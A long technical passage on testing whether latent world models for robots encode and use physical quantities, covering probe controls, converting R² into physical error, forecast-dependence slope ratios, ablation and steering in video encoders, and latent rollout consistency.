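A latent state can encode an object's position well but still represent its movements badly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training probes on pairs of successive observations. Each probe receives only the difference between the two latent states, z_{t+1} − z_t, and predicts the change in the physical quantity, x_{t+1} − x_t. Their simplest task was Two-Room, in which a dot moves through a door from one room to another.

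| Model | Position, linear | Position, MLP | Change, linear | Change, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.813 | 0.955 |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.907 | 0.997 | 0.674 | 0.928 |
| LeWM | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.958 |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.997 |

With an MLP probe, all four models look almost perfect on position, but three do noticeably worse on change in position. One likely reason is that a single step is short compared with the range of positions across the two rooms, so a readout error that is negligible for position can be large for a step. Another is that bent coordinates make the same step change the latent state differently in different places, and a probe given only the difference isn't given the dot's location.

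Delta-JEPA's near-perfect score should count for less because its training loss includes a decoder that has to recover the robot's actions from the difference between latent states. In Two-Room, the action largely determines how the dot moves, so the probe measures something close to what training already rewarded. Push-T is a better test because the block moves only when the disc pushes it. On Push-T, Delta-JEPA is ahead of LeWM on the disc's displacement, with a linear correlation of 0.995 against 0.954, but behind on the block's displacement (0.927 against 0.966) and rotation (0.924 against 0.959).

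### From R² to millimetres

An engineer needs an error in physical units. If a quantity varies with standard deviation σ over the test data, the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is

σ · √(1 − R²).

For a position with a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, this gives:

| R² | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32 mm |
| 0.99 | 10 mm |
| 0.999 | 3.2 mm |
| 0.9996 | 2 mm |
| 0.9999 | 1 mm |

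If an object's position varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a probe with an R² of 0.99 still has a typical error of 1 centimetre. For a robot that has to insert a part with a tolerance of 2 millimetres, bringing the typical error down to that tolerance takes an R² of about 0.9996. Even then, about a third of the errors exceed 2 millimetres if they follow a bell curve. Keeping 95% of them within the tolerance takes a typical error of about 1 millimetre, which corresponds to an R² of 0.9999.

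Published correlations are usually rounded too coarsely to settle such a question. A correlation printed as 1.000 may be as low as 0.9995, which corresponds to an R² of 0.9990 and an error of 3.2 millimetres in this example. The same R² also corresponds to different errors on different data. If the object stays within a small area, and its position has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to an error of 1 millimetre. A developer can therefore raise R² by testing on more widely spread positions, even if the model has not improved.

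The accuracy required for a hidden parameter depends on how strongly it affects the outcome. For the puck that glides 20 centimetres at a drag of 1 per second, predicting the stopping point within 1 centimetre requires knowing the drag to within about 0.05 per second. If drag varies among the pucks with a standard deviation of 0.3 per second, an R² of 0.97 is enough.

### Controls

The latent state cannot contain more information about the scene than the camera images do. A sufficiently powerful probe could read any visible quantity from the raw pixels at least as well as from the latent state. Training can make a quantity easier to extract, or it can cause the encoder to discard that quantity. A probe score measures how easily one probe extracts the quantity, and it means little until the developer compares it with the same probe's score without the training under test.

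The easiest control is to shuffle the labels. The developer reassigns the true values at random, by whole episodes if the quantity is constant within each one, and fits the probe again. Suppose there are 50 training episodes, each with its own drag, and the probe receives one latent state of 192 numbers from each. With a weak enough penalty, a linear probe can usually fit any 50 values exactly, even random ones, so a good fit on the training data doesn't show that the latent states encode drag. On the test episodes, a probe trained on shuffled labels should explain none of the variance. If it consistently explains some, information has leaked from the training set into the test set.

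An untrained encoder, with the same architecture but random weights, is a stricter comparison. Random image filters still respond differently to a dark puck on the left than to one on the right, so their outputs contain some information about position. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence that training helped.

Probe size also needs a control, because a large probe can do much of the computation that the encoder was supposed to do. If a small probe fails and a very large one succeeds, the latent state contains the information, but the large probe may have had to reconstruct the quantity from scattered cues. Fitting probes of several sizes to both the trained and the untrained encoder can show whether training made the quantity easy to read or the probe reconstructed it.

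Features from a network not trained on the robot are often the hardest control to beat. An, Jia and colleagues (2026) included this control in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*. Their system uses a small latent world model to steer a robot's policy, and corrects the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. They fitted ridge probes, with separate episodes for training and testing, to latent states from an encoder trained on the robot's task and to features from ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photos. In the Square task, the robot has to fit a square nut over a peg, and in Transport, two arms move a payload.

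| Task and quantity | Task-trained latent | ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| Square, gripper position | 34 mm | 29 mm |
| Square, gripper orientation | 10.5° | 10.4° |
| Square, object position | 30 mm | 30 mm |
| Transport, gripper positions | 87 and 57 mm | 77 and 61 mm |
| Transport, gripper orientations | 5.8° and 4.0° | 6.4° and 5.3° |
| Transport, payload position | 84 mm | 88 mm |

An and colleagues conclude that the learned latent state retains information about the robot's configuration and the object's position. That is correct, but on Square the probe recovers the same information equally well from ImageNet features. The Square results therefore give no evidence that the encoder learned the positions of the gripper and the nut from training on the task. On Transport, the probe does slightly better with the task-trained latent for the payload and for both orientations.

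The comparison has its own weaknesses. The probes were linear, so the task-trained latent might do better with an MLP probe. For the Robomimic tasks, which include Square and Transport, An and colleagues trained on only 20% of the official demonstrations, so the encoder had little data to learn from. They report no uncertainty for these errors either, and a difference of 5 millimetres may not be meaningful.

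LeWM's Push-T results include a similar control, although Maes and colleagues present it as a competing model. DINO-WM's encoder was never trained on Push-T, yet an MLP reads all three quantities from it about as well as from LeWM. LeWM's probe scores are therefore weak evidence that it learned physics, since a good general image encoder already makes the position of a visible block easy to read. The scores are good evidence of efficient compression, because LeWM's latent state has only 192 numbers, whereas DINO-WM encodes each image with roughly 200 times as many tokens.

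Hidden parameters, such as a puck's drag, are a more revealing target for probes. No single image shows drag, so generic image features can predict it only through accidental correlations in the recordings. If a probe on a model's memory of several frames clearly beats a probe on those features, as it could with the identical-looking pucks of Tan and colleagues, the model has extracted information about drag from the motion.

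Probe scores from different papers are also comparable only if the models were trained and probed in the same way. Maes and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.745 for PLDM's block angle on Push-T, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.998 for the same model and quantity. For LeWM's gripper position in a cube-moving task, Maes and colleagues report the higher correlation, 0.991 compared with 0.739. Maes and colleagues trained their models for 10 epochs and Zhang and colleagues for 50, which may explain part of these differences.

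### What a successful probe leaves open

Training and testing a probe requires true values of the quantity it predicts. A simulator provides all of these values, and a motion-capture laboratory provides positions and speeds, but a warehouse robot has no instrument that measures the friction under each box. Developers therefore have to probe before deployment and assume that the result still holds with new lighting, new objects and a worn gripper. They also have to choose the quantities in advance, so they won't discover that a model does not encode a puck's center of mass unless they think to probe for it.

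R² is an average over the test data, so it can be high even when a probe does badly on the frames that matter most, if those frames are rare. Suppose that a probe is off by 5 millimetres in 98% of frames and by 50 millimetres in the 2% in which the finger touches the puck. The root-mean-square error is then 8.6 millimetres. If the true positions have a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, R² is 0.993 despite the large errors at contact. LeWM's results may show a similar pattern. With an MLP probe, the squared error for the block angle is 0.021 on average, with a spread of 0.139. If that spread is over test frames, a small number of frames account for most of the error. Reporting errors separately for free motion and for contact would show whether the large errors occur at contact.

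An accurate probe does not show that the model uses what the probe found. In Two-Room, LeWM matches or outperforms PLDM on every probe that Maes and colleagues tried, but it plans worse, which they attribute to the predictor or the planning procedure. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 84% for LeWM, 97% for PLDM and 100% for DINO-WM, even though DINO-WM had the worst linear readout of the dot's position. On Reacher, a two-joint arm, Zhang and colleagues used an MLP to read the joint positions, with a correlation of 0.928 for PLDM, 0.651 for Delta-JEPA and 0.576 for LeWM. PLDM nevertheless reached its goals least often, in 64% of attempts, compared with about 80% for LeWM and Delta-JEPA.

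This can happen, for example, because a probe can read a single direction in which the latent state varies only slightly, while a LeWM-type planner adds up the differences in all directions. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWM on a simulated task with two balls. One ball bounces around by itself, and the planner has to steer the other to a target without a collision. Across pairs of images, the rank correlation between the distance separating the latent states and the distance separating a ball's positions was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and about zero for the controlled one, and planning failed. This test measures only distances, so a trained probe might still be able to locate the controlled ball. Even then, the ball's position would barely affect the planner's score. Zhu and colleagues respond by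 training the latent state to predict object positions, which makes the probe part of the loss.

### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If two pucks with different drag produce exactly the same latent state, no predictor working from that state can predict different glides for them. A developer who establishes that the information is absent therefore doesn't need to test whether the model uses it.

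It is hard to show that a quantity is absent from the latent state, because a probe can fail for other reasons. The quantity may hardly vary in the data, the images may not show it, there may be too few episodes, or the probe may be too simple. The predictor can also be much larger than the probe and may find information that the probe missed. A failed probe is therefore evidence of absence only alongside a positive control, in which the same probe, trained on the same recordings, succeeds with a different set of features.

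The cube-moving task in Zhang and colleagues' tests includes such a control. An MLP recovers which way the cube is turned from PLDM's latent states with a correlation of 0.904, so the images contain usable information about it, the recordings are sufficient, and this type of probe can find it. On LeWM's latent states, the correlation is −0.076. A larger probe might still recover something, and a differently trained copy of LeWM might do better. But this result, which requires no robot trial, is a good reason not to use that particular copy to place cubes at a given angle.

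## Whether the model uses the physics it encodes

A probe may accurately estimate a puck's drag from the latent state even though the predictor forecasts the same glide for every puck. Tan and colleagues therefore separate three properties of a hidden parameter. It is recoverable if some method can estimate it from the recorded observations, and readable if a simple probe can estimate it from the model's latent state. The model uses it if forecasts change with the parameter in the same way that real outcomes do. A parameter must be recoverable to be readable or properly used, but it can be either one without the other.

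PokeWorld, their simulated world of identical-looking pucks, makes it possible to measure all three, because the simulator sets each puck's mass, drag and stiffness.

### What the recordings contain

In each PokeWorld episode, the simulator draws new parameters and moves the puck according to the force law given earlier. Mass varies by a factor of six and stiffness by a factor of twelve, while drag ranges from 0.5 to 4 per second. Every twentieth of a second, the simulator records a 64 × 64 grayscale image, the position and velocity of the finger, and a touch signal. The touch signal includes the peak force within the step, because an average would erase the brief spike that reveals stiffness. Episodes mix sustained pushes, sharp strikes and free glides.

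To find out what is recoverable, Tan and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network to estimate the parameters directly from 16-step windows of the recordings. Its R² on held-out episodes is the recovery reference. (For mass and stiffness, all scores refer to the logarithm.)

| Recordings given to the network | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: puck's path from the images, actions | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
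| Contact: the same plus finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Contact: true puck motion, finger motion, touch, actions | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Free glide: images only | – | 0.99 | – |

During contact, even the puck's exact motion predicts drag with an R² of only 0.63, whereas images of a free glide give 0.99. Without the exact-motion result as a reference, a developer could blame a world model for missing a parameter that the recordings barely show. A world model can exceed such a reference, however. When Tan and colleagues trained one to also output the true parameters, a linear probe on it reached 0.46 for drag during contact, slightly above the corresponding reference of 0.41.

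### Receiving touch and predicting touch

Tan and colleagues then trained small JEPA world models, each with about five million parameters, that differed only in their inputs and prediction targets. All of them predicted latent states 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. The table gives the R² of a linear probe on the model's memory of the preceding 16 steps, for windows with contact.

| Inputs besides images | Targets besides latent states | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
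|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| finger motion, touch | none | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| none | finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| none | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| none | finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The stiffness readout is zero for a model that receives the full touch signal without having to predict it, and 0.43 for one that has to predict touch but never receives it. Small neural-network probes gave the same pattern, so the linear probe probably didn't cause it.

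The loss function explains this, because representing a parameter reduces squared error only if the parameter shifts the average outcome, and stiffness shifts the peak force far more than the puck's path. Tan and colleagues checked this explanation by reducing the weight of contact frames in the touch loss. Stiffness readout fell from 0.49 at a weight of 4 to 0.31 at 1, 0.10 at 0.25 and 0.00 at 0.

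The prediction horizon has a similar effect. Velocity barely changes the image a twentieth of a second later but changes it greatly 16 steps later. In models that received only images, adding the longer horizons to next-step prediction raised velocity readout from 0.30 to 0.64.

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a dataset of real robot manipulation with camera images and wrist force-sensor readings. They trained on 2,947 episodes from a Flexiv arm and tested on 12 tasks that the models had not seen. RH20T has no labels for mass or friction, so the probes predicted force.

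| Model | Current force | Force 0.4 s later |
|---|---|---|
| Receives images; predicts latent states | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Receives images; predicts latent states, pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Receives images, pose, force; predicts latent states | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Receives images, pose, force; predicts latent states, pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Untrained network that receives images, pose, force | 0.91 | 0.38 |

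A probe can recover current force even from the untrained network, so the trained model's score of 0.88 shows only that training preserved the signal. After training on latent states alone, the probe could no longer recover current force. The score of 0.47 for future force is better evidence of learning, because it exceeds both the untrained network's 0.38 and the 0.31 from assuming that the force stays the same. It also matches the 0.46 from a recurrent network trained on the raw sensor history.

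Unlike in PokeWorld, predicting force was not enough when the model received only images. The camera view in RH20T may show too little about how hard the arm is pressing. These results suggest including force-sensor readings in both the inputs and the targets if the latent state has to represent contact forces. They concern only readout, so they do not establish whether forecasts on a real robot respond correctly to a heavier or stiffer object.

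### Measuring forecast dependence

To measure whether a PokeWorld model uses a parameter, Tan and colleagues compare its forecasts across many pucks. Let θ be the parameter, y the true outcome, such as how far the puck moves, and ŷ the forecast. They fit one linear regression of y on θ and another of ŷ on θ, controlling for the starting state and the other parameters. The slope ratio is

S = (slope of ŷ on θ) / (slope of y on θ).

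If each additional unit of drag shortens the real glide by 4 centimetres and the forecast glide by 1 centimetre, S is 0.25. S is 0 if the forecasts don't change with drag, 1 if they change as much as the real glide does, and negative if they change in the wrong direction. Because the simulator draws the parameters at random, a slope is unlikely to reflect some other property that is correlated with drag.

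The model that received and predicted every signal did well on free glides. Its 16-step forecasts had a slope ratio of 1.04, although they were too short overall. The linear probe's drag readout on the same glides was well below the recovery reference, so a developer who relied on the probe alone would have underestimated this model.

The same model failed when the test started at the moment the finger released the puck, with a slope ratio of about −0.03 averaged over three training runs. The model may be continuing a slowdown it has already observed, which works in the middle of a glide but not before the glide has begun. Drag is also harder to estimate from the puck's motion during contact, so some of the drop in performance was unavoidable. But a planner needs the forecast before release, while it can still change the push.

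Tan and colleagues next tried to make the parameters more readable. They gave a baseline model the puck's position and velocity alongside the other signals, and trained a copy with additional "coordinate targets", quantities from which one can calculate a parameter directly. For drag γ, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps. When the puck is gliding, this change equals −4γ·Δt, or −0.2γ with 0.05-second steps, so predicting it amounts to estimating γ. A third model received the true parameters as inputs.

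| Measurement | Baseline | Coordinate targets | True parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, S with recorded actions | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Mass, S for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness, readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness, S with recorded actions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Stiffness, S for the effect of a push | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
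| Drag, readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag, S after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The effect of a push is the difference between the outcomes of two action sequences from the same start. For mass, one sequence pushes the puck and the other applies no force. For stiffness, the finger pushes in one sequence and retreats in the other. Planners use such differences to choose actions. Coordinate targets raised mass readout from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only 0.23 times as strongly as it should have.

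The size of the predicted effect was no more accurate either. With Δy for the true effect and Δŷ for the predicted one, Tan and colleagues report the error

E = Σ(Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ(Δy)²,

which is 0 for exact predictions and 1 for a model that predicts no effect at all. For pushes against a resting puck, E was 0.68 for the baseline, 0.72 with coordinate targets and 0.65 for the model that received the true parameters. On the same test cases, predicting one average effect for every puck gives 0.51. All three models therefore did worse than a constant.

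Stiffness is the only property in the table whose slope ratios are close to its readout. Peak force is one of the prediction targets, so ignoring stiffness directly raises the training loss.

Drag is the clearest example of a quantity that a probe can read from a model but the model's forecasts don't use. On free glides, a linear probe read drag almost perfectly from the model with coordinate targets, though its R² was 0.82 on a different set of glide windows. Yet the model predicted that pucks with higher drag would glide farther, so a planner using its forecasts would push a high-drag puck too gently. One possible reason is that separate output layers predict the coordinate targets and the future latent states from the same memory, so the first can use the drag estimate without the second using it.

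### Retraining only the forecast

A forecast can be poor because the memory lacks information or because the forecasting head handles that information badly. Tan and colleagues separated these causes by freezing the trained models and training new heads for the push test. Each new head received the frozen model's memory, the current state of the puck and finger, and the planned actions. One version learned to predict the latent state 16 steps later, and the other how far a push would move the puck compared with no push.

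| Frozen model | Training target of the new head | Error E | Slope ratio S for mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | future latent state | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Baseline | effect of the push | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Coordinate targets | future latent state | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Coordinate targets | effect of the push | 0.19 | 0.60 |

Changing the head's training target nearly halved the error. Giving the new heads the true parameters helped much less, and the head trained on future latent states still had an error of 0.33 when given them. Tan and colleagues conclude that the head's objective limits the accuracy of a predicted action effect more than the representation's content does.

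The slope ratios qualify that conclusion. When trained to predict the effect of the push, the baseline reached the same error as the model with coordinate targets, but its forecasts barely varied with mass. The contents of the memory therefore partly determined whether forecasts depended on mass. E alone is also an inadequate test, because a head can be fairly accurate on average by getting the typical push right and still be systematically wrong for the heaviest and lightest pucks.

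Developers can use this test to decide what to fix. If a new head trained on action effects does well, they can keep the encoder and memory. If the head does badly even though the parameter can be recovered from the recordings, they probably have to change what the model learns to represent.

### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

If a model has learned the laws behind its training data, that knowledge should help it with a new task governed by the same laws. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill the gaps in limited data in one way rather than another. The test has the model learn a new task and, unlike an ordinary probe, never examines its internal states.

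The test works as follows:

1. The researcher specifies the state that the model should have learned. For planets, it consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. They generate many small datasets in which the output is some function of that state.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They check how the copies extrapolate to new inputs. Two inputs with nearly the same state should receive similar answers from every copy, and two inputs with different states should often receive different ones.
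5. They compare the result with that of an oracle, a model given the true state.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

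Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational forces. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits the predictions. The search returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) for one sample of solar systems and to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in every sample.

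The comparison is evidence that the predictions do not follow one law across samples. The network does not necessarily compute the strange formulas, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, small differences between samples can lead to very different ones.

The oracle comparison also lacks a recovery reference. The oracle received the planets' masses, while the transformer received only positions. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The missing masses may therefore explain some of the error in the force's strength. They would not explain the poor force directions within our own solar system, since gravity always points toward the sun and the transformer had the positions.

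Vafa and colleagues also tested models that predicted moves in the board game Othello. They fine-tuned these models to output the whole board. The models often output a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the true one. They had retained enough of the state for their original task, which makes them closer to task-sufficient than to faithful, in the terms used earlier.

### Kepler's curves and Newton's forces

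Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argued that a few design choices explain the missing forces. One was how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly initialized vector, so the vectors for neighboring bins were initially no more similar than those for distant bins. After training, a linear readout of these vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the coordinate and turned a circular orbit into a blurred cloud. Such imprecise positions make it difficult to compute a force that depends on distance.

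With continuous coordinates as input, the transformer no longer needed to learn a map, but its errors built up, and forecast planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the forecasts more stable. With both changes, the transformer predicted orbits better than the best version that used binned coordinates.

Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. They used linear probes to look for the components of the gravitational force and for parameters of the orbit's ellipse, such as its longest and shortest radius.

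| Past positions available | Readout of force (R²) | Readout of ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the transformer seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it cannot fit an ellipse from the path alone. If r₁ and r₂ are two successive positions, then for a small time step Δt the next one is approximately

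r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a·Δt²,

where a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. To bend the path correctly, the transformer has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which is the force per unit mass.

The version with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who selected models by forecast error would choose it, even though force is less readable in it. Whether this is a mistake depends on the use. Liu points out in the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that people predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations. If nothing disturbs the ball, continuing the curve is enough. But a robot disturbs objects on purpose, and a puck's past path is not enough to predict the effect of the next push.

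The reply weakens the claim that transformers trained on prediction cannot represent Newtonian forces, but it does not settle whether the models use those representations. Its evidence comes from linear probes, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Vafa and colleagues instead tested how a model adapts to new tasks. Liu and colleagues also used simpler physics, with one planet per orbit and the same gravitational constant and solar mass throughout, so position alone determined the acceleration. A robot developer cannot simply shorten the model's memory to two frames, because the mass of a resting puck can be inferred only from earlier contacts, which would fall outside that memory.

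### Ablation and steering inside video encoders

Another approach is to change the network's internal activity and observe what else changes. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studies VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, and V-JEPA 2, the family of video encoders behind V-JEPA 2-AC. It probes every layer of the models.

One set of probes classified videos as physically possible or impossible. In the impossible videos, an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% roughly a third of the way through the layers. Accuracy jumped similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2 model, but not reliably in smaller versions. It was highest in the middle layers and declined toward the output.

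Joseph and colleagues also rendered videos of a ball moving in eight directions at seven speeds. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers. They could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the model, in the same layers where possible and impossible videos became distinguishable. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

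Joseph and colleagues used ablation, or disabling part of a network, to find out which computation these abilities require. A transformer divides a video into small patches and uses attention to update each one with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The researchers set the attention weights for nearby patches to zero in the Physics Emergence Zone and rescaled the rest.

| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Still-image classification |
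|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| nearby in space (7 patches) | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| nearby in time (3 steps) | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| nearby in space and time (3 patches, 1 step) | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The ablation barely affected classification of still images, so it did not simply damage the whole network. Local attention in these layers appears to matter for motion. The third row also illustrates the difference between encoding a quantity and understanding an event. Direction was still readable with an R² of 0.83, but the probe could barely tell possible videos from impossible ones.

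Joseph and colleagues then tried steering, which means changing the activity that encodes a quantity so that it represents a different value. They first looked for every linear combination of activations from which a probe could read direction. They trained a probe, removed the part of the activity it used, trained another probe on the remainder, and repeated this until the probes failed. Direction occupied roughly 40 to 50 independent dimensions in the Physics Emergence Zone.

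They next steered the activity, editing it so that the probes would all read the direction of motion as 90 degrees. To check the result, they trained a new probe on separate videos. Without steering, its reading differed from 90 degrees by 82.9 degrees on average, because the balls in the videos moved in all eight directions. Steering with one to five probes left an error of more than 50 degrees, while steering with 20 reduced it to 11.9 degrees.

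### No single unit for direction

Individual units in these layers respond to direction in a wave-like pattern. For motion in direction φ, the activity of a unit is approximately

b + c·cos(φ − φ₀),

where φ₀ is the direction to which it responds most strongly. The preferred directions of different units are spread around the full circle. Joseph and colleagues compare this ring with the way neurons in the visual cortex encode motion.

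A single unit of this kind cannot represent direction unambiguously. One that responds most strongly at 90 degrees has the same activity at 60 and 120. A monitor using only this unit could not tell those two directions apart, but a linear readout that combines many units can. Editing the encoded direction is harder than reading it because the information is redundant. Changing one unit, or one activation-space direction found by a probe, leaves most of the other copies unchanged.

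These results are evidence against finding one unit for each physical variable in large video encoders, but they don't rule it out in other models. Joseph and colleagues mention a transformer trained on simulations of differential equations, in which researchers could steer interpretable physical phenomena with edits in only a few dimensions. LeWM's much smaller latent state has less room for redundant copies of each variable, and searching for the right rotation of that state may separate the variables. Developers who need a separate number for each physical quantity would be wise to train the model to produce one.

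### What an edit can establish

In the steering experiment, Joseph and colleagues measured what a probe read from the edited activations, but not whether V-JEPA 2's predictor then forecast a ball moving at 90 degrees. The result confirms that they had found most of the linearly readable information about direction, but the predictor might not use it when forecasting. Their experiments also did not cover forces or contact.

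Even an edit that changes the forecast correctly doesn't prove that the model normally uses the physics it encodes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

Suppose the latent state has two numbers. The first, x₁, equals the puck's drag, but the predictor ignores it. The second, x₂, is always 0 in normal operation, and the predictor computes the glide in centimetres as

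20 − 20·x₂.

This model forecasts 20 centimetres for every puck. A researcher fits a probe and finds that x₁ + x₂ predicts drag perfectly, because x₂ is always 0. To test whether the model uses drag, they take a puck with a drag of 1, whose latent state is (1, 0). They shift the latent state along the probe's direction until x₁ + x₂ equals 2. The shift changes both numbers equally, so the new latent state is (1.5, 0.5), and the forecast falls to 10 centimetres.

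That is the correct glide for a puck with a drag of 2, but without the edit the model forecasts 20 centimetres for that puck as well. The edit could therefore mislead the researcher into concluding that the model uses drag. The state (1.5, 0.5) never occurs in normal operation. Such states are a general problem with edits, because a network's response to a state it never produces may be poor evidence of how it usually computes.

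A partial safeguard is to exchange only parts of the latent state that vary independently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that such parts can be recombined more or less freely without producing off-distribution states. But physical quantities in a world model often depend on each other. For example, changing the finger's position in the latent state but not the puck's may produce a state in which the finger is inside the puck.

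A safer experiment changes the physical conditions instead of editing the latent state directly. In simulation, a developer can run two episodes with the same starting state and actions but different drag, encode both, and compare the forecasts. In the invented model, both forecasts would be 20 centimetres despite the different drag, which exposes the error. On a real robot, a developer can put a weight inside a closed box and repeat the same pushes, although the added weight will also change the friction with the table.

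This experiment can show that forecasts depend on a parameter under the tested conditions, but not how. The model may forecast a glide correctly by estimating drag internally, by continuing an observed slowdown, or by using a rule that works only for familiar pucks. All three methods give the same forecast in the middle of an ordinary glide, so a developer has to test cases where their forecasts differ, such as a second push during the glide or a release with no slowdown yet observed.

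## Comparing latent rollouts with what really happens

Latent rollout consistency (LRC), a measure introduced by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, compares a model's forecast of a recorded episode with the latent states that the model's own encoder computes from the episode's camera images. It does not require the true physical values that a probe needs, or the control over mass and drag needed to compare forecasts across pucks. A developer can therefore calculate it from the logs of a warehouse robot that has no instrument for measuring friction.

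### Computing the score

1. Set aside recorded episodes that the model did not train on.
2. Encode the start of each episode.
3. Roll the predictor forward under the recorded actions, feeding each prediction back in and giving the model no further images. After H steps, this produces the latent state ẑ.
4. Encode the images that the camera recorded up to step H. This produces the latent state z.
5. Calculate the R² between ẑ and z across episodes, separately for each horizon H.

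For one latent number j, the R² is

R_j² = 1 − Σ(z_j − ẑ_j)² / Σ(z_j − z̄_j)²

where the sums run over episodes and z̄_j is the average of z_j. LRC is the average of these values, weighted by how much each latent number varies. The denominators then cancel, which leaves

LRC = 1 − (all squared errors) / (all squared deviations from the average).

Suppose the encoder gives 2, 4 and 6 for the first latent number in three episodes, and the rollouts predict 2.5, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 1.25 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 8, so R² is 0.84. If a second latent number has squared errors of 1 and squared deviations of 2, its R² is 0.5. LRC adds the errors and deviations across both numbers, which gives 1 − 2.25/10, or 77.5%. A model that predicts every latent state exactly scores 100% at every horizon. A model that always predicts the average latent state scores 0%,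 and a worse one scores below 0%.

Rotating the latent state doesn't change the score, because rotation preserves squared distances, but stretching one latent number changes the score by giving that number more weight. The scores of two models with different latent states are therefore only roughly comparable.

A low LRC can come from the predictor or the encoder. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider illustrated this without a learned model, by planning with the true simulator of CartPole, a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it. When they added noise to the simulated dynamics, LRC and reward fell together, although a probe could still recover the state perfectly. When they kept the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoding, LRC collapsed but reward could stay high. A low LRC is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove that the robot will fail.

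### A perfect score from an incomplete latent state

A high score can be misleading too. Suppose the finger in the puck world follows its commands exactly, and the latent state contains only the finger's position. The predictor can calculate that position from the recorded commands, so LRC is 100% at every horizon even though the model has no information about the puck. The latent state varies from episode to episode, so a check for total collapse would miss the problem.

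A predictor can score well without predicting the puck's motion, even when the latent state includes the puck. If the puck seldom moves and accounts for 1% of the latent state's variance, a predictor that always outputs the puck's average position loses only one percentage point of explained variance.

The two-ball experiment of Zhu and colleagues suggests that trained models can lose objects in this way. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that an encoder can discard both the pusher and the objects and still meet the prediction objective. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested a feature that the agent could not influence but needed for its task. Under four training objectives that used prediction without reward, a linear probe recovered this feature with about 0.51 accuracy, close to chance, although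 the latent states had not collapsed. With a reward signal in training, accuracy was 1.00.

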